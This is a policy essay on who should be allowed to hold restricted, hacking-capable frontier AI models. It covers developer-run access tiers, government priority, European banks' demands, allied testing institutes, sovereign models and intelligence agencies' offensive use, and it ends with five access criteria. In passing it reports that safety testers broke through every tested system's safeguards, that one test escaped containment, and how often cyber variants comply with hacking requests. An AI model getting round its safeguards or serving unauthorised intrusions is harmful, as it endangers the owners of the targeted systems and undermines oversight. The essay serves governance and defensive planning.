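OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers that require approval. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, which covers everyday defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. Red covers advanced work such as developing exploits to test a system, and is currently open only to approved businesses. According to its guide to the programme, OpenAI considers verified identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.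 The most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified. OpenAI does not state in the guide how many organisations have access or where they are.

OpenAI makes a serious decision when it moves an applicant from Blue to Red access, because a Red model complies with far more hacking requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, answered 95.0% of advanced hacking requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 2.0% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. The test measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers worked.

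Anthropic's main criterion for Glasswing was what an attacker could break, while OpenAI mostly considers who is asking for access and why. A regional water company with a good security team could qualify for Daybreak Blue but would be far too small to reach Glasswing's estimate of 100 million people.

Neither company's criteria ensure that the model goes where it is most needed. In April the NSA was using Mythos and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA, the agency that helps defend American infrastructure, had received only a briefing, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

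### The case for a small group chosen by the developer

The best argument for limiting access to a small group is that a few organisations maintain software that everyone uses. If the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw in Linux, a hospital that runs Linux benefits without having access to the model. Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company also reported that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the slow part of the work, so giving the model to another thousand organisations might mostly have added to the backlog.

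A small group is also easier to protect. At the assumed 1% annual risk of a break-in at each organisation, the chance of at least one break-in in a year rises from about 40% with 50 members to about 87% with 200 (1 − 0.99^200). The claims of unauthorised access to Mythos in April concerned a vendor's environment, which suggests that even a small group can be broken into in many ways.

The argument for giving selected organisations a head start weakens over time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and said some might release them without safeguards. A head start for 200 organisations does little to protect others unless repairs reach them before then. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need the most advanced tools.

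Leaving the choice to the developer alone is harder to defend. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The article also points out that selective access lets the companies restrict a model and still make money from it. A security firm that gets the model can build products its rivals can't match. That gives the developer a reason to favour good customers, though nothing public shows that either company has done so. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is denied the access it wants. In April, heise online noted that there was no global body to review such decisions.

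Developers know the model best and can act within hours, so they are well placed to run the checks. They could run them under criteria that someone else publishes.

### The home government first

If a government learns about a model's dangerous ability before anyone else, it can warn its hospitals and test the model with secrets it would never share. This is a reasonable argument for giving it early access, but not for also letting it decide which companies in other countries may use the model afterwards, or for how long.

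In practice the American claim has covered both, since private American companies got Mythos 5 back before allied agencies did. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would be trusted partners only in some cases. The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure critical minerals and other supplies for the AI industry. Washington therefore wants its allies' cooperation on supplies, which they could make conditional on access to models.

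"Home government" also covers agencies with very different jobs. CISA's position in April shows that a government can get access first while its own defenders get it late. Early access also need not be secret. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected after the June order that no rules described how the government could turn such a model off, or on what evidence. If officials published the grounds and a time limit, a foreign bank would at least know when to expect an answer.

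### The Bundesbank's argument for equal access

Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, argued for access on grounds of fairness. He told a conference in Rome on 21 April 2026 that governments had to prevent misuse, but that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

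Eight days later, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, made a more practical case to Reuters (Canepa, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). The only bank in the first group of Glasswing partners was American. Theurer said German banks knew about the threat but couldn't test which of their vulnerabilities the model would find. He wanted the European Commission and European governments to officially ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", for access. He also warned that businesses without the technology might come to depend on state help.

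Theurer's point about security is sound. Banks run a lot of software that no technology company in Glasswing will scan, and a failure at one bank can delay payments at others. This supports letting banks use the model regularly for defence, or at least offering a service that scans their code for them. Theurer spoke of Europe benefiting from "the insights", which can be shared without sharing the model.

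Nagel's point about competition is true, but if an unfair advantage were enough to justify direct access, nearly every company with a competitor would qualify. A bank that repairs its systems six months before its rivals has an advantage, and so does an insurer, an airline or a law firm. His argument therefore depends on which institutions count as "relevant", a word his reported remarks don't define. One could define it by what would happen to other people if the institution failed. A large clearing bank would then qualify easily, and a small savings bank that rents its software from a shared provider would not, although the provider should.

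Sources told Reuters in April that Anthropic planned to give European banks access soon. German organisations joined Glasswing in June, but it is unclear whether any were banks.

### Access for vetted allied institutes

Outside the developer's own country, allied institutes have the strongest claim to hold a dangerous model for supervised testing. There are few of them, they need the model only for weeks at a time, and their published results help governments that never get access. The main argument against them is that UK AISI, the most experienced, failed to contain its own test in July 2026. That failure is a reason to inspect any test environment, whether an institute's or a developer's, before a dangerous model is used there.

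*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a white paper by Andrew Rogoyski and Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, would extend the list to allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and people who respond to attacks. Developers would set up schemes to preserve or prioritise access for these groups, and governments would publish the criteria and the process. The proposal does not distinguish between types of access. Someone responding to an attack on a hospital needs a working model immediately, but has no use for a version with the safeguards removed for testing.

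Rogoyski and Woodward also want access guarantees between governments, not just commercial contracts, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). The June export controls support their argument. A contract with Anthropic could not secure access for a foreign customer once Anthropic was legally barred from serving it. ENISA lost access while some early American users, including Cisco, kept the preview version, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). An agreement with the US government would bind the party that cut off access. A president could still break the agreement, but that would mean breaking a promise to an ally.

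### Independence from American suppliers

The white paper argues that allied defenders need both access to these capabilities and "independent control" of them. These are separate demands, because a grid operator can defend itself with a model on Anthropic's servers as long as it stays connected. Only the risk of losing that connection justifies asking for control.

One way for a country to reduce that risk is to train its own frontier model. In Britain, a group that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model, according to RUSI. But Rogoyski and Woodward think competing head-on with the United States and China is nearly impossible for a country of Britain's size, because of the money, computers and talent required.

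They would rather run frontier AI locally, out of reach of what they call a "foreign kill switch". For a closed model, this probably means keeping a copy of the weights in Britain. The developer would have to trust Britain to guard the copy, and the US government would have to approve an export it could never reverse. That approval seems unlikely, since the administration hesitated even to let British testers send queries.

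Open-weight models are the easiest to get, and nobody can switch them off remotely. UK AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, which is close enough to be a useful fallback. More than 100 security experts and executives told the US government in June that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were arguing for an end to the export controls, but many also said they regularly used other models for this work, including open-source ones.

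The most capable open models are mostly Chinese, though. The University of Surrey notes that the United States has reportedly considered restricting their use domestically. If the United States asked its allies to do the same, an allied country's main supply of models and its fallback would both depend on the US government.

Rogoyski and Woodward add that a country with limited money currently gets more protection per pound from basic security than from training an advanced model. They said in August that AI did not yet find new ways into networks with good basic security. That is less certain now that two OpenAI models have succeeded against UK AISI's Zero Energy network, in December. No defenders were watching that network, so paying people to watch one may still be the better investment.

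The white paper uses satellite navigation as a warning to the United States. The possibility of Washington denying others the GPS signal was enough for Europe to fund Galileo and China to build BeiDou.

### No wide release at all

Some people think nobody should release the most dangerous models widely, on any terms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that users reach frontier systems only through hosted services or access agreements, so that every use is traceable to someone accountable. It also sets a capability ceiling above which developers should not build or deploy a system under any access scheme.

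The case for keeping such models from the public rests on how quickly they can be used to prepare an attack. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If any criminal could do the same, organisations that take two weeks to install an update would be exposed for nearly all of that time.

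But a model of this class is already on general sale. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic restricts the version without those safeguards. Whether that is enough depends on how well the safeguards hold, and UK AISI has so far broken through those of every system it has tested. Breaking them took expert effort, though, and a developer can watch for such attempts and close accounts, which it can't do with a downloaded model.

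Restricted models also lose their lead quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners in September, and it scored 61.7% on a set of simulated attacks. The company's widely sold Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% when Anthropic tested it without safeguards. No government can recall a model once it is public. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a personal newsletter, makes this point about DeepSeek V4-Pro, which its Chinese developer published in April under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

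These facts weaken the case for permanently banning wide release of one company's model, but not the case for delaying it. A delay of a few months is worthwhile if defenders use it to repair the most important software. The facts also don't weaken the case for a ceiling, which concerns models too dangerous for anyone to hold, including the developer. A ceiling would have to bind every developer, so governments would first need to agree on how to measure where it lies.

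### When the tester also wants to use the model

Governments have a stake in who may hold dangerous models, because an agency that tests a hacking model may also want to hack with it. In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos through Project Glasswing on highly sensitive government computers. The model found some vulnerabilities within hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*.

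Senator Mark Warner had described the result more dramatically at a hearing on 11 June: "This tool broke into almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The official, however, pointed out that finding a flaw within hours doesn't mean the model could exploit it in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The public evidence that Mythos found flaws is therefore stronger than the evidence that it broke in.

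The NSA reportedly uses Mythos to attack other systems as well as to look for holes in its own. Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The newspaper's sources expected the model to help the agency get into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations* reports that the sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting with live operations.

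A model may run the same commands whether an agency is evaluating it or using it to find flaws to exploit, so watching it work won't necessarily reveal the agency's purpose. Suppose a test on a government network turns up an unknown flaw in a router that a foreign ministry also uses. An evaluator would record that the model found the flaw and tell the manufacturer. An intelligence service may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it for years, leaving hospitals at home that run the same router vulnerable.

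Evaluating a model differs from using it operationally in whether the owner of the target agreed, who learns about the flaw, and what the agency keeps after the test. An agreement could settle these points in advance. It could require the agency to report flaws to manufacturers by a fixed date and to delete working exploits after the test, and it could give someone outside the agency's operational branch the right to read the logs. An evaluator may train a model further to find out what it can do, but has no reason to keep the trained version in service, so doing so is a particularly good sign of operational use.

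OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak already limit users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, which rules out breaking into a foreign ministry's systems. But a government can negotiate a separate contract with other terms, and the developer may have no way to check how the model is used on a classified network.

Intelligence services may still have legitimate reasons to use such models. Spying on hostile states is lawful in most democracies, and their adversaries will use AI too. But a service that wants a model for that purpose should ask for it openly within the government, under the laws that govern its other operations. If it gets the model through a testing agreement instead, developers will have reason to suspect every tester, and allied institutes will be less willing to share what they find.

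### Five criteria

These arguments suggest what an organisation should have to show before it holds a dangerous model.

- Need: it has an important task that published results, a partner's tests or a scanning service can't do for it.
- Competence: its staff can interpret the results and repair what the model finds.
- Security: its protection matches the version it holds, and someone else has checked it.
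- Accountability: a named person is responsible for the use, and an outsider can inspect the records. Whoever grants access publishes the criteria and hears complaints.
- Withdrawal: the grantor can end the access, for reasons both sides agreed beforehand.

The first four overlap considerably with the multi-tier proposal and with the older security principles that RUSI recommends, such as giving people only the access their task requires and setting an end date. Withdrawal is the most contentious, because the ability to cut off access reassures developers but worries allies. One compromise would allow an immediate cut-off for misuse or a break-in and require notice for any other reason. The notice would give a grid operator time to finish dealing with an attack or move to a fallback model.

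The table applies the criteria to four kinds of organisation.

| Organisation | Supervised testing | Regular defensive use | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | Yes, at first with an experienced partner | Yes, on federal software | Only for tests that need a classified network |
| Central bank | Rarely | Yes, on systems it runs | No |
| Power-grid operator | No, but it can supply a replica of its network | Yes, mainly through a scanning service or its suppliers | No |
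| Intelligence service | Through the national testing body | Yes, on its own systems | Only under separate law and oversight |

The BSI easily meets the test of need, because foreign institutes have little reason to examine the networks it defends. Its staff know how attacks work but have less experience evaluating frontier models, so a joint test with UK AISI or ENISA would be a sensible start. An outsider should check the test environment first. The BSI has no strong case for holding the weights until it has secret questions to ask and a facility that could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

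As a supervisor, the Bundesbank needs to know what the models can do to banks, and it can usually learn this from other people's results. It also helps run the euro area's payment systems, so it has the same need as any other operator of critical software. It should not scan the banks' code itself, because a bank might hesitate to give a list of the flaws in its code to the authority that can penalise it for them. The banks or their software providers could run the scans and report what they have repaired.

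Power-grid operators have a strong need for access but often lack the competence to use it. They can't always shut down a substation to install an update, so a list of 300 flaws may be of little use to them. The manufacturer of the control equipment should usually get access first, because it can write one repair for all its customers. A large operator with its own security team could reasonably have direct access as well, provided the model works on a copy of the network and never on the live controls.

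An intelligence service can show need, competence and usually excellent security. It will struggle with the other two criteria, because its records are secret and a developer can't withdraw a model that runs on a classified network. A parliamentary committee or a court with cleared staff could inspect the records and order the service to stop, which a developer's access programme can't do. Until such a body has that power over AI models, the service should get no more than a hosted model for defending its own computers, and should send its secret test questions through the national testing body.
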